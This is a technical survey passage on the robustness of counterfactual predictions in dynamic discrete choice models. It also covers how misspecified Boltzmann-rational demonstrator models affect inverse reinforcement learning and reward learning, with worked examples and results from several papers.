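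In the entry example, s is 0.020 for high demand and 0.035 for medium demand, so the prediction for medium demand is more sensitive. But the formula fails at larger values of δ. At δ = 0.05, it gives a range of 0.861 to 0.945 for medium demand, which includes probabilities below the true lower bound of 0.875. At δ = 0.15, it gives 0.895 to 1.004 for high demand, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

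The approximation is always symmetric around the Gumbel prediction, but the true bounds may not be. It also ignores constraints that limit the prediction only when the shock distribution is further from Gumbel. The local measure is useful for ranking predictions by their sensitivity, but a researcher who wants to know how wrong a prediction could be has to compute the actual bounds.

Other local measures deal with different kinds of error. Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measure how an estimate responds to errors in the statistics used to fit the model. Federico Bugni and Takuya Ura study small errors in the transition probabilities of the observed state. A prediction could look robust by either measure and still depend heavily on F.

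### How large is a given δ?

The divergence does not depend on the units of utility, but a value such as 0.1 has no obvious meaning. One way to interpret it is to find the shift in the mean of a Gumbel shock that produces the same divergence. A small shift of μ gives a hybrid divergence of about μ²/2, so δ = 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 0.45, which is half the subsidy in the entry example.

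The researcher can also plot the distributions that produce the bounds, or take the utilities found at a bound and check how badly they would fit the data if the shocks were Gumbel. A 2021 version of *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* does both in a study of marriage, where people choose between partners with different levels of education.

| δ | Shock differences at the upper bound, earliest cohort | Largest error in predicted match probabilities under Gumbel shocks, average across cohorts |
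|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost indistinguishable from logistic | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | Almost indistinguishable from logistic | 0.037 |
| 1 | Close to logistic | 0.114 |
| 10 | Visible kinks, with more weight in the tails for one pair of options | 0.240 |

What counts as a small δ depends on the application. A δ of 0.1 is hard to see in these plots, but in the entry example it is more than enough to eliminate the subsidy's effect.

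In the original marriage study, Pierre-André Chiappori, Bernard Salanié and Yoram Weiss assumed Gumbel shocks. They found that finishing a degree, rather than leaving college without one, reduced what white American women gained from marriage in the earliest cohorts, born in the 1940s, but increased it in the latest, born in the 1960s. At δ = 0.01, the bounds include both losses and gains in every cohort, so this change of sign depends on the Gumbel assumption.

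Most of the uncertainty comes from re-estimating the utilities. When Christensen and Connault keep the original utilities and let the shock distribution F vary without limit, the range is only about as wide as when both the utilities and F can change at δ = 0.01. A sensitivity check that changes the shock distribution but keeps the original utilities can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

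The published version also bounds a change in welfare in Rust's bus model. Christensen and Connault report that using a quadratic divergence instead of the hybrid changes these bounds by at most 4 per cent. A stricter divergence makes them 10 to 30 per cent narrower for δ up to 1, and at most 5 per cent narrower for larger δ. The choice of divergence matters much less here than the choice of δ. The confidence intervals are not much wider than those under Gumbel shocks.

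### Bounds when the assumed persistence may be wrong

Christensen and Connault vary the distribution of shocks within a period but assume that shocks are independent over time. Chen instead keeps the long-run distribution of a latent variable fixed and varies how its value in one period depends on its value in the last. The starting point is usually an autoregressive process. The neighbourhood contains every process with the same long-run distribution whose joint distribution over two consecutive periods is within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the starting process's. This allows for products whose quality usually changes slowly but occasionally jumps, for example.

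Requiring the long-run distribution to stay the same adds infinitely many constraints. Chen handles them with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies the best way to match two distributions and has fast algorithms for doing so.

In Chen's study of new cars, the price elasticity changes by at most 6 per cent in France, the least sensitive market. The estimated benefit to consumers of an extra $3,000 subsidy for electric vehicles changes by up to 25 per cent in France and Britain, and by up to 103 per cent in Germany. But the benefit never falls below $309 million in Germany, $1.24 billion in France or $2.58 billion in Britain. The 103 per cent change in Germany must therefore be an increase, since a fall that large would make the benefit negative. The assumed process affects the size of the gain to German consumers, but not the conclusion that they gain.

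Chen also estimates how the labour supply of New York taxi drivers responds to a temporary change in pay. The estimated response varies by up to 77 per cent for weekday drivers and 43 per cent for weekend drivers.

Besides global bounds and a local measure, Chen proposes finding the smallest divergence that would change the answer by a given amount, such as 5 per cent. This is often the most practical of the three, because a policymaker may know which answer would change a decision but has no reason to choose a particular δ.

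### Restrictions that narrow the bounds

The bounds are sometimes informative even when F can vary freely, although the entry example supports the common objection that they are too wide to use. The 2019 draft also considers a tax on two firms that might enter the same market. With normal shocks, the predicted probability of a monopoly falls from 0.750 to 0.143. Across every F that fits the data, the probability after the tax ranges from 0 to 0.379, so the tax cuts the probability by about half or more.

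When the bounds are too wide, the researcher can add restrictions that are weaker than a full specification of F. Restrictions on utility are often the easiest to defend. In the bus model, assuming linear costs reduced the largest errors in the inferred payoffs from a factor of over 1,000 to about five. If linearity is too strong, Norets and Tang's linear program can instead require costs to rise with mileage, or to rise at an increasing rate.

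A researcher can also restrict how the shocks to different actions relate to each other. One such restriction is exchangeability, which means that F stays the same if the actions swap labels. With two actions, exchangeability makes the difference between the shocks symmetric. This symmetry was one of the assumptions that raised the lower bound in the rebate example from 10 to 19 per cent.

With more actions, full exchangeability is often too strong. It requires every pair of shocks to be equally correlated, so the shocks to two office jobs can't be more correlated with each other than with the shock to a manual job. In the marriage study, Christensen and Connault use a weaker version that lets the relationship between two options' shocks depend on how far apart the options are in a circular ordering. This made the bounds about 67 per cent narrower for δ up to 1 and 53 per cent narrower at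 δ = 10. At δ = 0.01, it also restored the evidence that the gain from finishing a degree had risen over time.

Restrictions on the shape of F can rule out contrived distributions directly. Christensen and Connault's method can limit the probability that F assigns to any interval. An upper limit rules out spikes and a lower limit rules out gaps, so together they would exclude the distributions behind the extreme predictions for the entry subsidy. Norets and Tang's method can instead keep each quantile of the shock difference within a chosen distance of the logistic quantile. For example, a researcher could start with a limit of a tenth of the logistic standard deviation, or 0.18 when σ = 1, and relax it step by step.

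Some extensions widen the bounds instead. Christensen and Connault show how to give each observed state its own F, with a separate limit on its distance from the Gumbel, so that maintenance costs could be less predictable for old buses than for new ones. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues also bound predictions in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, but they take F as known. Their range and a range over F therefore measure different uncertainties, and neither includes the other.

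The researcher should choose restrictions before seeing how much they narrow the bounds, because a restriction chosen only to get a precise answer is no better than the Gumbel assumption it replaces. It also helps to add the restrictions one at a time and report the bounds after each. If the sign of a policy's effect becomes clear only after the researcher assumes exchangeability, readers can judge whether that assumption makes sense for the actions being modeled.

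## What the softmax rule says about a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from examples of what they do, usually so that a machine can pursue the same goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer has to supply a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and the robot learns by trial and error to earn a high total. Nobody knows how to write this function for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A person can instead demonstrate the task, and a program infers the reward function from the demonstration.

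The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Machine-learning researchers call u(x,a) the reward and v(x,a) the Q-value, but they face the same problem as economists studying Harold Zurcher and his buses. Demonstrators do not always take the action that looks best, so the learner needs a model of their choices, and researchers usually pick the softmax rule. Why choices vary may not matter to an economist who wants to predict behaviour, but it matters for a machine that acts on someone's behalf, because the machine has to select which of her unusual choices to copy.

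### The softmax rule without any shocks

Suppose a learner watches taxi drivers and records the miles of motorway, the miles of local road and the number of left turns on each trip. Many decision rules would produce the same average totals. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) choose the rule with the highest causal entropy, the one whose choices are hardest to predict from what the driver has seen so far. This avoids adding any pattern that the totals do not require.

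The solution gives each total a weight. If u(x,a) is the weighted sum of what action a adds to the totals, the rule is the softmax with σ = 1, and W(x) follows the same log-sum recursion as in the dynamic logit. The learner finds the weights in three steps:

1. Guess the weights and work backwards from the last period to find W and the choice probabilities.
2. Work forwards from the first period to find the average totals that these probabilities produce.
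3. Raise the weight on any total that is higher in the demonstrations than in the model, lower it in the opposite case, and repeat until the totals match.

The third step adjusts the weights along the gradient of the log-likelihood. An economist who fits a dynamic logit with linear utility by maximum likelihood, using the same transition probabilities, therefore gets the same weights.

A single choice shows why entropy and Gumbel shocks lead to the same formulas. Suppose a person chooses the probabilities q(a) to maximize

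Σ q(a) v(a) + σH(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a)

H(q) is the entropy of her choice. Softmax probabilities maximize her objective, and the maximum is σ log Σ exp(v(a)/σ). Kang applies this result in every period and proves that someone who maximizes reward plus entropy behaves exactly like someone with mean-zero Gumbel shocks of the matching scale. Both have the same values v and produce the same sequences of states and actions, so an observer can't tell them apart with any amount of such data.

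When outcomes are random, it matters which kind of entropy is maximized. A level crossing that is sometimes closed makes a trip less predictable, but the driver did not choose that randomness. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a whole trip into a part from such events and a part from the driver's choices. Causal entropy includes only the second part. Maximizing the total instead would favour routes with uncertain outcomes, which Rawat and Rust describe as a bias towards risk-seeking.

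Ziebart and colleagues also prove that their rule has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss, among rules based only on the average totals and how states evolve. This is a good reason to use the softmax for prediction, but not to treat the weights as the driver's wishes, because the proof makes no assumption about why she drives as she does.

### Why the choices vary, and what a helper should do

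Suppose one action is worth 2 units more than another and σ = 1. The demonstrator then takes the worse action 12 per cent of the time. A helper has learned these values and offers to take the better action every time. The table shows the average effect on the demonstrator under four explanations of her behaviour.

| Explanation | Effect of the helper | What she would want |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs that the helper cannot see | −0.13 | To decide herself, or to be asked first |
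| Mistakes | +0.24 | The better action every time |
| A taste for randomizing | −0.13 | Both actions, in the same proportions as before |
| Costly information | +0.57 | To be told which action is better |

The dynamic logit assumes the first explanation. When the demonstrator takes the action that looks worse, she has a reason that the helper cannot see, and overruling her loses the benefit of acting on it. A helper that could also observe her circumstances could take over the work without this loss.

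If her unusual choices are mistakes, each one costs her 2 units. The helper prevents them and should not copy them.

If the demonstrator has a taste for randomizing, the loss is the same as with private payoffs, because entropy adds as much to her utility as the shocks would. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices. The entropy term makes more sense as a training device. To learn the value of actions that look inferior, a reinforcement learner has to keep trying them, and an entropy bonus makes it do so. That is no reason to think a human demonstrator has the same preference.

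The fourth explanation comes from Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. Their chooser does not know the payoffs but can study them first. She decides what to find out and pays λ for each unit by which the information reduces her uncertainty, measured by entropy. The best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

P(a) = exp( [ v(a) + α(a) ]/λ ) / Σ exp( [ v(a') + α(a') ]/λ )

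The weight α(a) is higher for actions that looked promising before she studied them. If all the actions looked alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula is the ordinary softmax with λ in place of σ. The table's figure of 0.57 assumes equal weights and λ = 1. Of that gain, 0.24 comes from better choices and 0.33 from not having to gather information. The helper can provide this gain only if it already knows which action is better.

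When the weights differ, a learner that omits them will mistake habit for preference. Suppose a shopper buys a familiar brand 90 per cent of the time overall. In Matějka and McKay's model, she also buys it 90 per cent of the time when the two brands are equally good. Under an ordinary softmax model, those choices would imply that the familiar brand is worth 2.2λ more. A helper using that estimate would keep buying it even when the other brand was better by as much as 2λ.

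Their model also treats new options differently. The chooser ignores an action she knows to be a duplicate. Adding a distinct action can make an existing one more likely, which is impossible when choices maximize utility plus random shocks. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) extends the approach to repeated decisions. The extended model fits choice data as well as a dynamic logit does, but its chooser leans towards a default rule, so its predictions for new conditions differ.

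A learner can distinguish between some of these explanations with evidence beyond the original choices. For example, it can let the demonstrator reverse each decision without penalty. Someone who made a mistake should reverse her worse choices more often than her better ones, while someone with private reasons should keep both. The learner can also show her the payoffs clearly, which should make her choices more consistent if she lacked information but would not change them if she already knew the payoffs.

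### Two models with the same name

Researchers use the name "Boltzmann-rational" for two models that differ in how the demonstrator values the future. In one, she expects the log-sum value W(x') in every later state, which gives the values v(x,a) of the dynamic logit. In the other, she values each action as if all her later choices would be optimal:

v*(x,a) = u(x,a) + β Σ p(x'|x,a) max over a' of v*(x',a')

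Both models then apply the softmax rule to these values. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of value soft and the second kind hard. Maximum causal entropy methods also use soft values.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use hard values. They start with a prior distribution over reward functions and update it after each observed action. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(αv*(x,a)), where α, the counterpart of 1/σ, measures confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. Rawat and Rust point out that this treats random choice as error and leaves the shocks out of future values, so the demonstrator plans as if she will make no errors later.

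The names do not reliably show which model a researcher has used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reserves "Boltzmann-rational" for hard values, while *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses "Boltzmann policy" for the entropy version. *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations* (2022) applies the softmax to optimal values and describes the result as maximizing reward plus entropy, which in general is true only with soft values. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) distinguishes the two versions correctly but wrongly states that nobody had used the hard one to model demonstrators. The equation for future value is a more reliable guide, since it contains a log-sum if the values are soft and a maximum if they are hard.

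The difference can be large. Suppose σ = 1 and there is no discounting. Branch A leads to ten actions worth 1 each, and branch B leads to a single action worth 2.

| | Soft values | Hard values |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1 + log 10 = 3.30 | 1 |
| Value of B | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.79 | 0.27 |

With soft values, the demonstrator usually chooses A because she expects one of the ten actions to suit her when she gets there. With hard values, the number of actions does not matter. Soft values make sense if the actions are ten different jobs, but not if they are one job listed ten times, because the model adds value for every listed action.

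Now suppose the learner sees the demonstrator choose A and B equally often. With soft values, it infers that the action after B is worth 2.3 more than each action after A. With hard values, it infers no difference. A helper that must pick one action would choose B in the first case and be indifferent in the second.

As with different shock distributions, comparing fit cannot settle this if the reward function can take any form. With hard values, for example, the learner can match any positive choice probabilities by setting v*(x,a) to σ log P(a|x) and subtracting the discounted future value to get the reward.

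Changing the available actions can distinguish the soft-value model from the hard-value model. Suppose the demonstrator chooses A and B equally often, and then nine of the ten actions available after A are removed. The probability of choosing A should fall from 50 to 9 per cent under soft values but stay at 50 per cent under hard values.

Neither model describes someone who knows that she makes mistakes and does not enjoy them. Suppose branch C leads to two actions, worth 3 and 1, and branch D leads to one action worth 3. If σ = 1, she will take the worse action 12 per cent of the time after choosing C. C is therefore worth 2.76 to her, and she chooses it 44 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under hard values and 53 per cent under soft values. She might avoid C to protect herself from a bad choice, but a learner that assumes soft values would conclude that something about C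 is unpleasant.

### Routes that share a road

When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(total reward/σ). This is because the route's probability is the product of the choice probabilities at each junction, and the intermediate soft values cancel in that product. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) uses this result to connect maximum entropy methods with recursive logit, a dynamic logit in which a traveller chooses one road at a time until she reaches her destination.

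*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compares soft and hard values in an example with three equally good routes. Two routes share a first road and separate later, while the third is separate from the start. Soft values give each route a probability of one third. With hard values, the driver is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, so the separate route gets a probability of one half and the other two get one quarter each. If all three routes separated at the first junction, hard values would also give each a probability of one third.

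They call this dependence on the order of junctions a defect, because the route with the highest reward may not be the most likely. But the equal split is not always better. If the first two routes differ only in their last block, most people would consider them nearly the same route, and 50 per cent for the third is more plausible. The probabilities depend on the number of routes under soft values and on the number of roads at each junction under hard values, but neither method accounts for how much the routes overlap.

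They also tested both models on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| | Soft values | Hard values | Fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distance predicted correctly | 78.8% | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct | 53.0% | 50.4% | 43.1% |
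| Average log probability of the actual route | −6.85 | −7.91 | – |

Soft values do better on every measure, and the differences are statistically significant, but the improvement in predicted routes is small. The last row implies that the typical route was nearly three times as probable under soft values, but this may partly be because the soft model considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes, which leaves less probability for bad ones. The results favour soft values for road networks, where different routes are usually different options, but they do not show why the drivers' choices varied.

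### The econometric assumptions as claims about a person

Additive shocks with a single scale σ imply that the demonstrator's error rate depends only on how much worse the alternatives are. A chess player would therefore give away a pawn as often in a simple endgame as in a complicated position, provided the value differences are the same. Real players find some positions harder and make more mistakes in them, and a learner that ignores this will infer that they care less about pawns in those positions.

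A single σ also rules out a demonstrator who concentrates or panics when the stakes are high. Additive shocks leave the reward weights unchanged, so they cannot represent a driver who is in a hurry today and cares more about every minute than usual.

Conditional independence implies that, given the current state, past mistakes don't affect the chance of another. Ramachandran and Amir similarly require the demonstrator's behaviour not to depend on her earlier actions and observations. This excludes learning, fatigue and false beliefs. Suppose a driver wrongly thinks that the slower of two roads is faster and takes it ten days in a row. If the faster road is worth 2 units more and σ = 1, the softmax gives this sequence a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. The learner will conclude that she likes the slow road, and a helper that relies on this conclusion will keep sending her down it.

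Conditional independence also requires that a shock affect the next state only through the recorded action. Distraction violates this condition if it makes a driver take the wrong exit and brake late, but the data don't record her braking. The learner would then attribute the effects of distraction to the exit.

With independent Gumbel shocks, listing near-duplicates of a bad action also raises the predicted mistake rate. If the only bad action is worth 2 units less than the good one and σ = 1, splitting it into five slightly different movements raises the rate from 12 to 40 per cent, although the task is the same.

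With the Gumbel formula, the learner also infers how bad a mistake is from how often the demonstrator makes it. Suppose a driver picks the slower lane 10 per cent of the time and runs a red light on one approach in 1,000. If we ignore later consequences, the learner infers a reward loss of 2.2σ for the slower lane and 6.9σ for the red light. A planner that maximized this reward would run a red light to avoid four slow lanes. But if the driver ran the light because her attention lapsed, the frequency measures how often she is distracted rather than how much she minds running it.

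Choices reveal only the ratio of reward to σ. If a learner assumes the same σ for several demonstrators and adds up the rewards it infers, it can therefore give a careful person with weak preferences as much influence as a careless person with strong ones.

Finally, both economists and reward learners usually assume that the demonstrator knows the true transition probabilities. If she misjudges what an action will lead to, the learner attributes the resulting choice to her reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that avoids this problem because the reward could be taken as known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers could then infer the players' beliefs from their choice of serve, and they attributed poor choices to mistaken beliefs. A robot learning to scramble eggs can't take the reward as known, because the reward is what it is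 trying to learn.

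## Errors in learned rewards when the demonstrator model is wrong

No demonstrator follows the softmax rule exactly, but only some departures from it cause serious errors in the learned reward. Researchers worked out much of the theory between 2022 and 2024. Most work since then has tried to improve the demonstrator model or to do without one.

### Getting the best action right

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong model of the demonstrator. The learner picks a reward function that reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour under the assumed model. Skalse and Abate judge this learned reward by two standards. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The stricter one requires it to rank all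 policies in the same order as the true reward does.

The Boltzmann model with hard values, in which the demonstrator expects to choose optimally later on, does well by the weaker standard. The learned reward is certain to have the right optimal policies if she takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best action more often than any other (and equally good best actions equally often). This doesn't require the Gumbel formula, because independent normal or Laplace shocks to the same values would also make the best action the most frequent one.

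Correlated shocks can break this condition. For example, a worker might value each of two similar office jobs 0.1 more than a manual job. Under a nested logit with τ = 0.2 and σ = 1, she chooses each office job 28 per cent of the time and the manual job 44 per cent. A learner that assumes independent shocks would assign the manual job the highest reward.

By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong scale σ. Suppose a cook oversalts one dish in ten and burns one in a thousand. By the tail ratios given earlier, a burnt dish is 3.1 times as bad as an oversalted one if the shock differences are logistic, but only 2.4 times as bad if they are normal. Both models imply that she wants neither, but a robot forced to choose between three oversalted dishes and one burnt dish would accept the oversalted dishes under the logistic model and the burnt dish under the normal model.

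By the stricter standard, maximum causal entropy, which uses soft values, is also robust only to a wrong σ, and it lacks the Boltzmann model's simple guarantee about the best action. Suppose branch A leads to ten actions worth 2 each and branch B to one action worth 1. A demonstrator with hard values and σ = 1 chooses A 73 per cent of the time. A soft-value model fitted to these choices explains much of A's popularity by the number of actions after it, and so values the action after B at 1.3 more than each action after A. A robot using this reward would wrongly go to B.

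If the learner assumes that the demonstrator never makes mistakes, no departure from that assumption is safe. All three models also fail the weaker standard if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought small errors in either would presumably do little harm, but left the question for later work.

### A measure of error from 0 to 1

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) needed a distance between reward functions to study small errors. The sum of squared differences would be misleading, because doubling every reward creates a large difference without changing any ranking. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs would also count as close together, even though they rank everything in opposite orders.

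Their measure, called STARC, removes the differences that do not matter before comparing:

1. Take all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by terms that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as the terms in h from the discussion of the zero point. Pick the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum.
3. Do the same for the other reward function. The error is half the straight-line distance between the two results.

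An error of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. For a single choice between three actions, the first step only subtracts the average reward. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the errors are as follows.

| Learned rewards | Error | Best action correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
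| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | No |

An error of 0.5 can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on which actions the learner confuses. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but their formula gives 0.71 for orthogonal rewards and 0.5 for rewards at an angle of 60 degrees.

### Why the worst cases are so bad

Skalse and Abate prove that in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce an error close to 1 in the learned reward. These models include the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. For example, when σ = 1, a demonstrator who values one action only 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time. Lowering that share by half a percentage point reverses the inferred ranking.

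Fixing the size of the reward does not help, because terms that do not affect the ranking can make up most of that size. But the result is less worrying if σ reflects real payoffs that the learner cannot see, since confusing two nearly equal actions then does the demonstrator little harm. It is more serious if she has strong preferences and makes many mistakes.

The result for the discount factor is harder to dismiss. If actions affect future states, even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a reward error of about 0.5 or more. This is because the terms in h, which choices don't determine, cancel only at the discount factor the learner assumed. If that is 0.99 and the true one is 0.98, a bonus of 0.01h(x') remains each time someone reaches state x'. The bonus is 1 if h(x') is 100, and the choice data place no limit on h.

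A similar result holds for the transition probabilities. In both cases, the proof allows any reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is kept.

### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for rewards with a few unknown parameters, assuming that the data identify them. They measure modelling error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's true and assumed choice probabilities.

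In the worst case, a learner can get the reward badly wrong even when its model of the demonstrator is almost right. If actions are continuous, then for any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost as the model predicts but for whom the squared error in the learned reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance possible. This demonstrator is much more likely than the model predicts to take the actions in the data set, but only within intervals around those actions so narrow that the overall divergence from the model stays tiny.

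In Hong and colleagues' example, the action and the reward parameter θ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and higher values of θ favour higher actions. The demonstrator's θ is close to 0, but she greatly overvalues actions in a tiny interval around 1. The learner sees the single action 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues point out that real biases are unlikely to match the data so closely.

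They rule out such cases by requiring the logarithm of each choice probability to be strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Then, on average over data sets,

(squared error in θ) ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence at the true θ)

With unlimited data, the learner's estimate differs from the true θ only if it fits the data better, and the improvement in fit is at most the divergence. Because of the curvature, a value at distance d from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least cd²/2. The distance d between the true θ and the estimate is therefore limited, because cd²/2 cannot exceed the divergence.

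The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the maximum error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The bound also depends heavily on the constant c. In a choice between two actions whose values differ by θ, with σ = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of one action. For a divergence of 0.001, the error in θ is at most 0.15 if P must lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and at most 1.4 if P can be as low as 0.1 per cent. A wrong model can again cause the largest errors when some actions are rare.

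The concavity condition can fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues give an example on a nine-square grid, where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If the demonstrator moves up, that is evidence for two separate ranges of θ, and a small modelling error could shift the estimate from one to the other.

They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, but the bound is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 500, which rules out almost nothing. The case for optimism therefore depends mainly on their experiments:

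- In three grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares, a demonstrator could head for a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer square worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner had to infer the value of the goal from someone who either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily.
- In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, the learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observed moves. The simulated demonstrators misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning to play.
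- Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad that was off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the group, then gave the learner models of the demonstrator that ranged from near-optimal play to this imitation.

In every experiment, a smaller divergence went with a smaller reward error, and no small divergence caused a large error. But the learner had to infer only one number. The imitation program also pooled data from ten people and chose each move from the current state alone, which removes individual habits and repeated mistakes.

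The two sets of results are compatible. Fitting three or four well-understood parameters is closer to the setting of Hong and colleagues, while training a neural network to represent the reward is closer to that of Skalse and Abate, because the network can absorb large terms in h.

### A wrong rationality coefficient

In theory, the rationality coefficient 1/σ is the safest part of the model to get wrong. With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function, using the wrong value only rescales the learned reward.

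With little data, the learner also relies on a prior distribution over rewards, which fixes their likely size. Suppose the demonstrator chooses the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time, the true coefficient is 1, and the learner's prior for the value difference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The table shows the learner's most probable estimate of this difference, and the choice probability it implies, if exactly 90 per cent of the observed choices are of the better action.

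| Assumed coefficient | Value difference, 10 choices | Probability, 10 choices | Value difference, 1,000 choices | Probability, 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 78% | 4.3 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 86% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 89% | 1.1 | 90% |

Assuming the wrong coefficient changes only the units of the estimate with 1,000 choices, but it also changes the predictions with 10 choices, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero and the assumed coefficient determines how strongly.

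Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a method that estimates a probability distribution over hard values and then derives the rewards from it. They chose four coefficients that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in grid worlds. For each demonstrator coefficient, they trained the learner assuming each of the four coefficients in turn, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They then compared the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action in situations outside the training data.

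With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less rational than it really was. With more data, this advantage faded, and how closely the assumed rationality coefficient matched the true one explained more of the results. Overall, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was safer than overestimating it.

This is useful guidance for similar problems but not a general rule, because in the table above the overestimate gives the better prediction from 10 choices. The safer direction probably depends on the prior and on whether the learner has to predict behaviour in states it has not seen. The demonstrators in the experiment were exactly Boltzmann-rational, so the model was wrong only in its coefficient.

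### Better models of the demonstrator

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner cannot infer both the reward and the demonstrator's biases from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. For example, the driver who keeps taking the slow road may like it or misjudge it. Every remedy therefore adds an assumption or another source of data.

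**Similar trajectories.** The softmax rule counts near-duplicate trajectories separately. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed correcting this by reducing the weight of each trajectory according to how many similar ones are available. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, the two that nearly coincide each count for about half, so the third gets a probability of about 50 per cent. The modeller has to choose a measure of similarity, which replaces the assumption of independent shocks. In a user study, this model explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model. It also recovered rewards more accurately in simple simulations where the true reward was known.

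**Systematic deviations.** Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan's 2022 model drops the assumption that mistakes are independent over time. The demonstrator draws a whole policy at random, with better policies more likely, and follows it throughout. After she takes a slow road twice, the model predicts that she is more likely to take it again. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the model predicted people's actions about as well as programs trained to imitate people, with far less human data. However, the game's reward was known, so the experiment tested prediction rather than reward learning.

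Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, replace a fixed error rate with assumptions about how the demonstrator improves over time. One assumption is that her average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her most recent action, but cannot reliably learn how much better one action is than another, because once she stops making mistakes, her behaviour no longer shows how much worse the other actions are.

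If she keeps choosing by the softmax rule while her estimates of the values converge to the truth, the observer can recover the values from how often she takes each action, given σ and a convention for the zero point. Her continuing mistakes make her preferences easier to measure, provided the mistakes follow the assumed formula. These results are theoretical, and several guarantees for the softmax learner are still conjectures.

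**A coefficient for each comparison.** Developers of language models often ask people which of two responses is better and fit a reward to the answers. The usual model gives the first response a probability of Λ((r₁ − r₂)/σ), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and Λ is the logistic function. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let the coefficient 1/σ vary:

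1/σ = Λ( k(t − D) )

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias, k controls how sharply the coefficient falls, and t controls the point at which it falls.

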